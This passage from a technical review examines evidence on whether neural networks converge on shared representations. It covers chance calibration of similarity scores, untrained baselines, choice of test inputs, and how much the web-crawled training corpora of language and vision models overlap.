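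Once CKA divides by the size of each table, its chance level grows roughly as d/n. Shi and colleagues give the exact average CKA after random pairing as √(r_A × r_B) / (n − 1), where r is a network's effective number of dimensions. This is lower than the network's width if the inputs vary mostly along a few directions. With 1,024 inputs, two networks would score 0.05 by chance if each had 50 effective dimensions, and 0.29 if each had 300. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of width.

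The other cause is that Huh and colleagues searched the pairings of layers for the best score. A model with 12 layers and one with 24 have 288 pairings, and doubling the depth of the larger model raises that to 576. The highest of 576 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 288. This effect grows slowly with depth, but it adds to the effect of width because deeper models are usually wider too.

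Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling, a procedure they call calibration:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, exactly as in the original analysis.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the picture of a lighthouse may now go with the caption of a ferry. Use the same shuffle for all layers of that network.
3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again, and again keep the highest. Whatever similarity remains comes from chance, width and the search.
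4. Repeat this many times. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, including the real one.
5. Sort them and take the 191st from the bottom as a threshold, so that unrelated networks would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
6. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by one minus the threshold. Results below zero count as zero, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a pair of large models scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.14 for the small pair and 0.08 for the large pair, so the large models now look less alike than the small ones, even though their raw score was higher.

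Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on random numbers, where it reduced the false similarity to zero. They then repeated the comparison between language and vision models, using all 204 pairs of 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each score, they calculated how strongly it rose with the language model's ability.

| Score | Correlation with language ability, raw | After calibration |
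|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after rotating one space onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. With a form of CKA that responds only to short distances, they found no alignment after calibration, so the distances between neighbours do not seem to match across models. They call the convergence on neighbours the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and describe it as a weaker form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

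Calibration removes similarity that would arise even if the inputs were unrelated. It cannot remove the effect of shared training data. If two models represent lighthouses similarly because they were trained on the same articles, that similarity appears only when their inputs are matched, so shuffling the inputs destroys it. The same would happen if the similarity came from the world the data describes. A calibrated score is therefore evidence that the networks have something in common, but either shared data or a shared world could explain it.

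### Comparison sets of millions

A test set of 1,024 pictures contains few good neighbours for any one picture. Koepke and colleagues, in the April 2026 version of their paper, give the example of the caption "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog", which names a Dutch island. Among 1,024 captions, its neighbours in the language model included ones about a beach in Wales and a Swiss mountain. Among a million, they included ones about a beach on Schiermonnikoog and a map of its national park. A photograph of the lighthouse does not show the island's name, so a vision model is unlikely to pick the same neighbours when the set contains many other lighthouses.

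Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in larger sets, first a million pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million captioned web images from LAION. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicate pictures that the researchers had failed to remove.

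Still, 0.008 is far above chance. Ten random neighbours out of 15 million would give an overlap of about 0.0000007, so the models agree roughly 12,000 times as often as chance. Koepke and colleagues give a figure of about 800, which matches the chance level for one million rather than 15 million. They reply that a multiple of chance is the wrong measure, because two representations that were really the same would agree at every level of detail, and an overlap of 1% shows only partial agreement. That is a fair objection to full convergence, but it does not explain why the models agree so much more than chance, which is what the shared-data and shared-world explanations are meant to account for.

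Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the set grew, so a larger set does not always lower the overlap so much. But the models in these pairs probably also shared more training data than a text model and an image model do. One pair was two sizes of OpenLLaMA. A shared modality, shared data, or both could explain why the scores stayed stable.

The overlap between pictures and text also stayed stable when k was always one hundredth of the set's size. In a set of 15 million, each input then has 150,000 neighbours, a group as broad as "ships" or "buildings". The original experiment used about the same proportion, with ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhoods Gröger and colleagues call local are coarse.

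Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, whose pictures have class labels, to see where the models disagree. They took one query picture from each of 1,000 classes and had each model pick its nearest neighbour from a set with up to 49 pictures per class. With 49 per class, the vision model picked a picture of the right class 46.1% of the time, and the language model, working from captions, did so 58.0% of the time. Both picked the same item only about 11% of the time. With one picture per class, they picked the same item 23.1% of the time, often a wrong one, such as a library for a bookshop.

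The 11% figure can support either side. At this level of agreement, two models that both recognise a bookshop usually pick different bookshops. But with 49,000 pictures in the set, chance would give only about 0.002%, and agreement stayed near 11% as the set became denser instead of falling towards zero.

Another result in the later version of the paper fits less well with the idea that the models differ mainly in fine detail. RSA agreement between pictures and text within a single class reached 77–85% of the ceiling for image models, compared with 51–58% for all pairs together. Some of the mismatch must therefore involve how the models place items from different classes.

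Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend. They tested 55 models and looked at those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the original study, on at least one benchmark. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones, and their similarity to the vision model levelled off. The line predicted the new scores less accurately than their average would have.

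The trend partly continued when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, or by how well a model predicts Wikipedia text. The original trend also measured ability by how well models predict text. A model that improves at arithmetic may have learned nothing new about what lighthouses look like. Koepke and colleagues also kept the vision models the same while the language models improved, so their results do not show what would happen if both improved together.

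### Shared structure and shared distances

Two replies from the autumn of 2026 question what these studies compared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues compared two measures that differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain the contrast between the scores.

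You et al. therefore added a global score that doesn't compare distances. A minimum spanning tree joins all the inputs without loops, using the shortest total length of links, like a road network that connects every town with the least road. For 1,024 inputs it has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score stayed above chance after calibration for every pair and generally rose with model size. It also closely tracked neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

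You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models, after adjusting for overall scale. At a moderate level of strictness, a 10% difference reduced a link's weight to about 0.39. Neighbour overlap then kept 39.2% of its original value and tree overlap kept 34.9%. At ten times that strictness, both kept less than 6%. The rise in overlap with model size also flattened, which is more informative than the drop itself because the rule can only lower scores. They conclude that models increasingly share structure, both locally and globally, without sharing distances.

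Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but doubt that the tree is a separate global test. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. If it did not, adding that link would close a loop, and removing the loop's other, longer link from the same input would give a shorter tree. In the language and vision models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links, which connect clusters of neighbours, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

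They also tested whether language and vision models order all distances the same way and differ only in how they stretch them, as models A and C do. Allowing any such stretching, rather than only a change of scale and offset, explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch. So the models also order distances differently, and they share only part of their structure.

According to Shi and colleagues, the studies reach different conclusions because some use stronger tests than others. Neighbour overlap is a weak test, and two models can pass it while failing CKA. Huh and colleagues use a mathematical argument to predict that representations will agree on all distances, which is a much stronger condition than the overlap they measured.

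Shi and colleagues say that keeping k at 10 while adding inputs to the comparison set restricts the test to ever shorter distances, which accounts for at least part of the fall in agreement. In their own experiment, making the set ten times larger reduced the typical overlap between vision and language models to about 27% of its previous value. Chance overlap falls to 10% of its previous value, so agreement rose relative to chance despite the drop in overlap. For language models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, overlap hardly changed. Koepke and colleagues also describe the larger sets as a finer test, so the two groups disagree less about the numbers than about how much fine agreement "convergence" requires.

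Their criticism of the calibration matters more for the question of global convergence. The threshold comes from the highest score in each shuffled search, so it tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best real score. If one layer of a large model has an unusually high effective dimension, it can raise the threshold for the whole model even though the real similarity is in other layers.

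Shi and colleagues checked this on four families of language models. The figures below are rank correlations between CKA and model size.

| Family | Highest CKA over all layers, raw | The same, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the score, but not in Pythia, where the score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

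The fall from 0.86 to 0.45 depends partly on how the correction treats layers, so it cannot by itself rule out global convergence. However, these results do not establish that models converge globally. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers separately, before taking the maximum, would preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but this calibration reversed the trend.

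### Untrained networks

A shared architecture may also make networks' representations alike. Almost all large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pass information between the words of a text. Untrained networks have the architecture but have learned nothing, so comparing their representations gives a baseline for its effect.

*Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained versions of the models and 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbour overlap with k = 5 was also higher for the untrained versions, at 0.592 against 0.435. The paper concludes that models start out similar and training makes them less so.

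Other studies contradict this. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared seven language models on 200 questions and found a much lower CKA between untrained versions than between trained ones. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured neighbourhood overlap in untrained language models from nine families. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* compared two small models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, on a few dozen words and found that the result depended on which similarity score was used.

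| Study | Score | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Convergence Without Understanding* | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| *Convergence Without Understanding* | Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* | CKA | 0.46 on average | above 0.5 for every pair |
| *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* | Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
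| *To Align or Not To Align* | Neighbourhood overlap | 0.4–0.8 within a family, about 0.35 between families | not compared here |

Part of the conflict comes from a weakness of CKA. Trained language models often have a few coordinates with very large values. If one coordinate varies by about 1,000 from input to input while the others vary by about 1, it contributes roughly a million to an inner product and each of the others contributes about 1, so the kernel reflects little except that coordinate. Two trained models whose oversized coordinates respond to different things will get a CKA near zero, even if the rest of their vectors agree closely. Random networks have no such coordinates, so their CKA can be higher. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* gives this explanation for its own result. Neighbour overlap is less affected because it uses only the ranking of neighbours.

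The test inputs probably explain why neighbour overlap between untrained networks ranges from almost nothing to more than half. A random network still preserves some information about its input, such as its words and length. The 800 questions came from four benchmarks with different formats, so two random networks could group them by benchmark without having learned anything. The few dozen words were chosen in pairs that are related in meaning but look different, such as synonyms. A random network can't relate "boat" to "ship", so two of them would share neighbours only by chance. Shang and colleagues compared directions between inputs and also found scores near zero for untrained networks. That result may likewise depend on relations that networks learn only through training.

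The overall CKA of 0.612 for trained models in *Convergence Without Understanding* also needs careful interpretation. The study located the layer at which a simple classifier could first predict whether a model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, and the overall figure presumably combines the two. In the earlier layers, trained models were about as alike as untrained ones. The study also did not subtract CKA's chance level, which can be large with 800 inputs and vectors of more than a thousand numbers. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* corrected for that bias and found that training increases similarity.

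A high score between untrained networks would not prove that architecture explains the similarity of trained ones. *To Align or Not To Align* compared trained language models with untrained ones and found a neighbour overlap of only 0.2 to 0.4, so training replaces most of the neighbours a network starts with. Two models could start out similar because of their architecture but still owe their similarity after training to their data. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would therefore be wrong, and with the scores in *Convergence Without Understanding* it would give a negative number.

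Among trained models, whether architecture appears to affect similarity again depends on the score. In most language models, each word can draw only on earlier words, while FLAN-T5's attention runs in both directions. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* reports CKA of 0.16 to 0.42 between three models with one-directional attention, and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. Neighbour overlap did not separate FLAN-T5 from the others in this way. Architecture may still be a cause of similarity, but no one has yet measured its share consistently across scores.

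*Convergence Without Understanding* adds that models may share information without using it. One classifier predicted from a model's vectors whether that model would answer correctly. When trained on one model and applied to another, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from a model's vectors changed 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers. The classifier's gain over guessing is small, so it is weak evidence about whether models share this information or use it.

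### Checks before asking about data

A similarity score can be evidence about the effect of training data only if researchers have ruled out simpler explanations, such as chance. To estimate the score expected by chance, they need to shuffle the inputs and repeat the whole analysis, including any search over layers. Correcting for chance can itself distort a trend, so the result should also hold at layers chosen in advance.

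Shuffling assumes the inputs are interchangeable. Gröger and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when a test set contains groups, such as several photographs of one lighthouse. Researchers then have to restrict the shuffles to keep the groups intact. They should also remove near-duplicates, which two models can match without agreeing about anything else.

How the vectors are prepared needs a separate check. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing models. Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis of BLOOMZ at a layer halfway through the network, with and without this step. The rank correlation between neighbour overlap and model size was 0.84 with it and −0.92 without it. For CKA, the correlation fell from 0.70 to −1.00 when the step was removed. Neighbour overlap survives calibration, but its trend with model size depends on how outliers are handled, so the trend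 is not yet evidence that either the world or shared web data makes representations alike.

A score also needs a lower and an upper baseline. The lower baseline comes from comparing untrained networks of the same design on the same inputs and layers, which shows how much similarity arises without learning. The upper baseline comes from comparing two models trained on the same data from different random starting points, which shows how much agreement can be expected. Reporting the score at several values of k, relative to the size of the test set, shows whether the models agree only on broad categories or also on finer detail.

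Some of these problems are smaller in an experiment that tests the role of data. If researchers train several networks of the same design and size and change only the training documents, width and the number of layer pairs are the same in every comparison, so differences in model size can't explain differences in the scores. Researchers still need to measure the chance level, because training can change a network's effective dimension.

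## Choosing the inputs on which models are compared

The similarity score for two networks can depend on which inputs researchers use to compare them. Training directly shapes how a network responds to its training examples, while its response to other inputs depends on how it generalises. Networks that learned the same examples equally well can generalise differently. If the test inputs come from data that both networks trained on, a high score may show only that both learned those examples.

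### Wikipedia captions and common words

Huh and colleagues took their captions from Wikipedia, and most language models are trained on Wikipedia. A language model may therefore have been trained on the caption "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" and the article around it.

This is a greater problem when both models process text, because they may have learned the same sentences. Most of the vision models in the test weren't trained on captions, so a language model can't match them just by having memorized the wording. But the article also contains facts about the island, which could help the language model represent this caption better than a caption about an obscure place.

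Familiarity with the text could also help explain why similarity tends to rise with a model's ability. Larger language models memorize more of their training text, so they may handle Wikipedia captions better partly because they have memorized more of Wikipedia. Koepke and colleagues found that similarity still tends to rise with a model's ability to predict Wikipedia text, which is compatible with this explanation. Captions that people wrote after the models finished training would be a better test.

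This was less of a problem in the comparison of 78 vision models. Huh and colleagues list only two of them as trained on Places-365, the source of the test pictures.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* measured the effect of familiarity more directly. It ordered English words by frequency and, 500 words at a time, compared language models with text-embedding models, which are built to turn text into vectors. Neighbour overlap was highest for the most common words. The trend remained when the test was limited to words that every model treats as a single token, or to nouns, verbs or adjectives.

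Overlap was lower for rarer words, falling roughly in line with 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. Sampling error follows the same rule, so four times as many examples halve the error. The paper concludes that models have noisy estimates of a shared signal, and that more examples reduce the noise. The signal could be facts about the world or the habits of web authors. Since "dog" is common in almost any large collection of English, two models trained on entirely different documents would probably show the same trend. Greater agreement on common words is therefore not in itself evidence of shared documents.

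### Web text, new sentences and invented words

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took 10,000 sentences from each of DCLM and FineWeb, two collections of filtered Common Crawl text. Over all pairs of sentences, RSA averaged about 0.53. When they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models being compared, the score fell to about 0.10. With 2,000 neighbours it was about 0.31.

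Part of this drop comes from how they selected the pairs. If two sentences are very close in one model partly by chance, they will tend to be farther apart in the other. Selecting pairs that are close in either model includes many such cases, which would lower the score even if the models were equally noisy at every distance. The gap between 0.10 and 0.53 also doesn't favour either explanation, since networks could learn broad patterns more reliably than fine detail whether the similarity comes from shared documents or from a shared world.

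Similarity was lower on 2,000 control sentences from a brain-imaging study than on the DCLM and FineWeb sentences. This looks like an effect of familiarity, but the control sentences also differ in other ways. Nearly all are six words long, and half were chosen or edited to produce unusually high or low predicted brain responses, which led to fragments such as "ASY would Azerbaijan subs taken MIT." Similarity was also lower on the other 1,000, which are natural sentences from sources that include news and the web. The odd fragments therefore can't explain the whole difference, but sentence length still could.

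Another of Wu and Khosla's experiments is better evidence about familiarity, although they designed it for a different purpose. They had DeepSeek-V4, a language model from 2026, write 750 sentences on everyday topics. All 16 models they compared are older, so their training data can't have included these sentences. RSA was still 0.47. It was 0.44 when one of the two models received paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when it received the same words in random order.

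Wu and Khosla warn that scores from different experiments aren't strictly comparable. Still, the models' representations of sentences they had never seen were substantially similar, even when the wording differed, so memorizing the test sentences can't explain most of the similarity. The models may still have learned about the topics from the same documents. DeepSeek-V4 also learned to write partly from web text, so its sentences probably share some of that text's patterns.

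The choice of sentences also determines what kind of similarity the comparison measures. In a varied set, sentences differ mostly in topic. RSA hardly changed when one model received sentences such as "The president advised the doctor" and the other received the same sentences with the roles swapped. Swapping the roles moves a sentence's representation only slightly compared with its distance from sentences about other things, so this result doesn't show that the models ignore who advised whom.

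However, models represent more than topic in similar ways. Within groups of 50 sentences with the same meaning, RSA averaged 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 across sentences with different meanings. The sentences in each group describe the same situation, so the models must be representing differences in language, such as word choice, grammar or length, in similar ways. The world outside language can't directly explain that similarity.

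Wu and Khosla also removed meaning and sentence structure separately and gave both models the same altered input. To remove meaning, they replaced words with invented ones of similar length and spelling. Ordinary sentences scored highest.

| Input | Meaningful words | Sentence structure | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with one invented word | Most | Yes | about 0.48 |
| Shuffled list of a sentence's content words | Yes | No | 0.38 |
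| Sentence with invented content words | Only words such as "the" and "of" | Yes | 0.34 |
| Shuffled list of invented words | No | No | 0.31 |

Both explanations predict that similarity will fall as the input loses meaning, because the models have learned less about it. The remaining 0.31 can't come from facts about what the words refer to, since the words are invented. It could come from the length of the lists, from how the models split unknown words into tokens, or from English spelling patterns, which any large collection of English text contains.

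Scores also depend on the layer being compared. For a second set of sentences and lists, written by people, the lists of invented words scored at least as high as the sentences in the earliest layers. The sentences scored higher only in later layers. A high score from an early layer may therefore be weak evidence of what the models have learned.

### Vision models on 23 sets of images

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether results from one set of images hold for another. They compared 64 vision models on 23 image sets, including everyday photographs, satellite images and medical scans. For each set, they calculated CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models, then correlated the scores between sets.

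The correlation averaged 0.756. If two models are more alike than another two on photographs of flowers, they will usually also be more alike on satellite images. But at that correlation, one set's scores account for only about 57% of the variation in another's, and scores can be higher overall on one set than on another. Results for aircraft, retinas and tissue samples carried over least well to other sets.

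The training objective, the task a network learns to perform, had the clearest effect. Models that learned to match images with text were the most similar to each other. Relative similarity carried over best between image sets for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and least well for supervised models, which learn to assign labels. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's representations to particular categories, which may not suit other images.

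The image-text result could also be due to the training data, because only image-text models had trained on the largest web collections, which contain billions of pictures. This problem affects the contrast between self-supervised and supervised models less, since 16 self-supervised and 21 supervised models had trained on the same ImageNet collection. This suggests that models can learn from the same pictures and still differ in how they generalise.

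Ciernik and colleagues also compared four network designs, each with one version trained on ImageNet and one on Places-365. Relative similarities carried over better among the Places-365 models. The researchers suggest that a narrower training set leaves fewer possible solutions, in which case consistency could reflect specialisation more than an accurate model of reality. But four models form only six pairs, so each correlation within a group is based on only six points.

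On ImageNet, many pairs of models classified images well but had low similarity, as measured by CKA. However, accurate models tended to be similar on most datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers or pets. Ciernik and colleagues think that ImageNet's varied categories and backgrounds let models succeed with different strategies, while telling similar flowers apart requires particular features. They conclude that whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds depends on which images are used to compare the models.

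The ImageNet result also shows that familiarity with the test pictures doesn't guarantee that models represent them similarly. The pictures came from ImageNet's training set, which 37 of the 64 models had trained on, yet accurate models weren't especially similar on them.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) gives an even more extreme example. It measured CKA between 23 language models on four kinds of text. On Wikipedia articles, the pair with the lowest average score, 0.106, was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, which presumably share much of their training data. Oversized coordinates could again be lowering CKA, so the low score may reflect how CKA is computed more than a difference between the models.

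A small informal experiment repeated the comparison of image classifiers on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's usual thousand categories. The models remained similar on these photographs but not on randomly generated images. This is only an illustration, and it fits both explanations, because ImageNet-O's unfamiliar objects appear in the same kind of web photograph, while random images reflect neither the real world nor photographers' habits.

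### Pictures that make models agree

Researchers can also raise or lower a similarity score by choosing individual inputs. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) did this with the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs from the original image-text test. They rotated the spaces of four vision models to fit each other as closely as possible, then measured how far the models' vectors for each picture lay from their average.

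Vision models agreed more with language models on pictures where the vision models also agreed with each other. These pictures scored up to twice as high as randomly chosen pictures, or pictures on which the vision models disagreed, on a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours. Removing the quarter of pictures with the most disagreement raised the score for every vision-language model pair, and removing the quarter with the least disagreement lowered it.

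Hosseini and colleagues do not establish why models agree on some pictures more than others. Some of the pictures that produce agreement may show a single clear subject that almost any caption would mention, which would fit the shared-world explanation. Others may show subjects that are common on the web and have standard captions, which would fit the shared-data explanation. Counting how often each subject appears in the training data could help distinguish these possibilities.

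The choice of vision models may also have contributed. Two of the four were versions of CLIP, whose training includes captions, so the average may have favoured pictures whose visual arrangement resembled the arrangement of their captions. But the effect was also nearly twofold for DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) found little correlation between the images on which artificial vision models agree and those on which brain regions agree. If agreement depended only on how clear an image is, we might expect models and brains to agree on the same images. The result therefore suggests that agreement also depends on how the models learn or what they learn from, though noise in brain scans would weaken any correlation.

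### Familiar, unfamiliar and meaningless inputs

A study of whether shared data explains similarity should test at least three kinds of input. Familiar inputs come from data that both models were trained on. Unfamiliar inputs should be new examples of subjects that both models were trained on, such as recent photographs of lighthouses or newly written captions. Meaningless inputs, such as invented words or random pixels, show how much similarity arises when there is no subject to learn about.

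The sets should be as alike as possible except in familiarity and meaning. They need the same number of inputs and a similar range of lengths, and the familiar and unfamiliar sets should cover the same topics. Otherwise, a lower score could have the same cause as the low scores on six-word sentences.

Varying the style of the unfamiliar inputs also helps. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), for example, tests networks on 8,233 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds as well as on ImageNet's full scenes. Pictures from cameras that nobody aimed would add still more variety.

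| Result | If shared documents cause the similarity | If shared samples of the web cause it | If a shared world causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High only on familiar inputs | Expected | Unexpected if the new inputs resemble web material | Unexpected, because the subjects are the same |
| High on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, low on meaningless ones | Possible, if the models generalise alike from those documents | Expected if the new inputs resemble web material | Expected |
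| High on new web-style inputs, low on the same subjects in another style | Possible | Expected | Unexpected, unless the new style hides information about the subjects |
| About equally high on all inputs | No support: architecture or simple properties such as length may be the cause | No support, for the same reason | No support, for the same reason |

When researchers know what two models were trained on, they can add examples to the comparison that are in only one model's training data. If shared documents make representations alike, the models' representations should be more similar on examples in both training sets than on comparable examples in only one.

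## Finding out which training data the models share

To sort test examples by which models trained on them, researchers need to know the training data, and most developers don't publish theirs. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that even developers who let anyone download their models usually disclose only basic facts, such as the training set's size and main sources. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Meta divided Llama 3's data by type (about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text), while Google and Alibaba gave no proportions for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Meta's breakdown doesn't show where the text came from.

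Some researchers have tried to infer the mix of training data from the model itself. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) examined tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because a tokenizer's vocabulary reflects the text used to build it. For Meta's first LLaMA, the method estimated 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages, whereas Meta had reported 4.5% books and 82% web pages for the model's training data. The researchers suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mix of text. If so, the method can't replace disclosure, because a tokenizer's mix can differ from its model's.

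### How Common Crawl becomes training text

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how developers turn web crawls into training data. It covers a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its training data along with its models. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The developers then sorted these by topic and quality and trained on 3.15 billion of them, about 1% of the original documents.

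The resulting corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, has 5.93 trillion tokens. Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of them directly and another 2.6% through FineMath, a set of mathematical pages from the same archive. Most of the rest comes from academic PDFs (13.6%) and code (6.9%).

LLaMA took a similar share of its training data from Common Crawl as Olmo 3 did. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that 67% came from five Common Crawl crawls between 2017 and 2020, and another 15% from C4, which is also made from Common Crawl. The two models differ much more in their use of Wikipedia, which supplied 4.5% of LLaMA's data but only 0.04% of Olmo 3's. Neither figure counts copies of Wikipedia pages in Common Crawl, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists wikipedia.org among Common Crawl's most frequent domains.

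*Dated Data* (2024), *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) and *DataComp-LM* (2024) describe other widely used corpora.

| Corpus | What it takes from Common Crawl | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | One crawl, from April 2019 | None |
| The Pile | Random parts of crawls from 2013 to 2020 | 21 other datasets, including Wikipedia |
| RefinedWeb | Crawls from 2008 to February 2023 | None |
| FineWeb | 96 crawls | None |
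| DCLM-Baseline | Pages that a quality classifier scores highly | None |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 104 crawls, up to December 2024 | PDFs, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia |

The choice of filter matters as well as the choice of crawls. For LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues kept pages that resembled those cited by Wikipedia articles. The developers of DCLM-Baseline and Olmo 3 instead favoured pages that resembled OpenHermes, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit. Two developers can end up with similar text from crawls that share no pages if they use the same filter, or with quite different text from the same crawl if their filters differ.

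### How much the corpora overlap

For English, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that half of the unique documents in RedPajama, a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, came from C4. This overlap was intended, since RedPajama uses C4 as a source. Searches can also easily miss overlap. C4's documents made up only 0.04% of mC4-en, although mC4-en came from a larger selection of the same crawls and has only about ten times as many documents. The researchers suspect that exact comparison fails to match the same pages because the two collections format them differently.

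Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, avoided this problem by searching for near-copies. They broke each document into overlapping strings of five characters and counted two documents as near-copies if they shared about 80% of their strings. They report that over 40% of tokens across seven Arabic corpora were duplicates. Based on their counts, about half of the Arabic documents in C4, CulturaX and FineWeb-2 had a near-copy in at least one other corpus. The share was 28% for ArabicWeb24, whose developers filtered Common Crawl for Arabic, and under 1% for FinePDFs, which contains PDFs instead of web pages.

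Some of this overlap is also intended, since CulturaX combines two earlier corpora, one of them a version of C4. Results for Turkish and Hindi were similar, but English corpora may share fewer pages, because there is much more English text and two developers may each keep only a small part of it.

Corpora can differ even when they come from the same archive. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to identify which corpus a passage came from. Choosing among C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, the model was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine-learning researchers on the same task.

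Formatting explains some of the differences between web datasets. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and other formatting, accuracy at telling C4 from FineWeb fell from 87% to 72%, still well above the 50% expected by chance. The remaining differences affect what models learn. A small model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 46.1 on RefinedWeb, compared with 35.1 for one trained on RefinedWeb itself. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

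Two models trained on Common Crawl may share half of their training documents or very few, and their samples of the web can differ in style and content.

### Where image models get their pictures

Builders of image-text datasets such as LAION and DataComp search Common Crawl's pages for links to images that have alt text, a short description a web author can attach to an image. According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), they usually then download the images, filter the image-text pairs, and release only the links and text. Website owners may later remove or replace an image, so two teams that use the same links at different times can train on slightly different images.

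DINOv2, the image model in many of the comparisons with language models, learns from images without captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, collected 1.2 billion images from "a publicly available repository of crawled web data". They don't name the repository, but the description fits Common Crawl. They then searched for images that resembled those in ImageNet and several smaller collections, typically taking the four closest matches to each image in the large collections. The final training set has 142 million images, of which roughly 100 million resemble ImageNet images, according to *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023).

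Language can thus indirectly influence a model that never trains on text. ImageNet's builders took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched the web for pictures of each noun. DINOv2's training set inherits many of those subjects. If DINOv2 and a language model both separate dogs from cats more finely than they separate kinds of jellyfish, one reason could be that English speakers have many more names for breeds of dog. The similarity would then come from shared human habits, even if the models had no training documents in common.

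Other image models have a clearer link to Common Crawl. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes training Web-DINO on images from 15 crawls between 2021 and 2023. The images were not selected for their resemblance to ImageNet and similar collections, so comparing Web-DINO with DINOv2 could help show how much such selection matters.

### The models in the original image-text experiment

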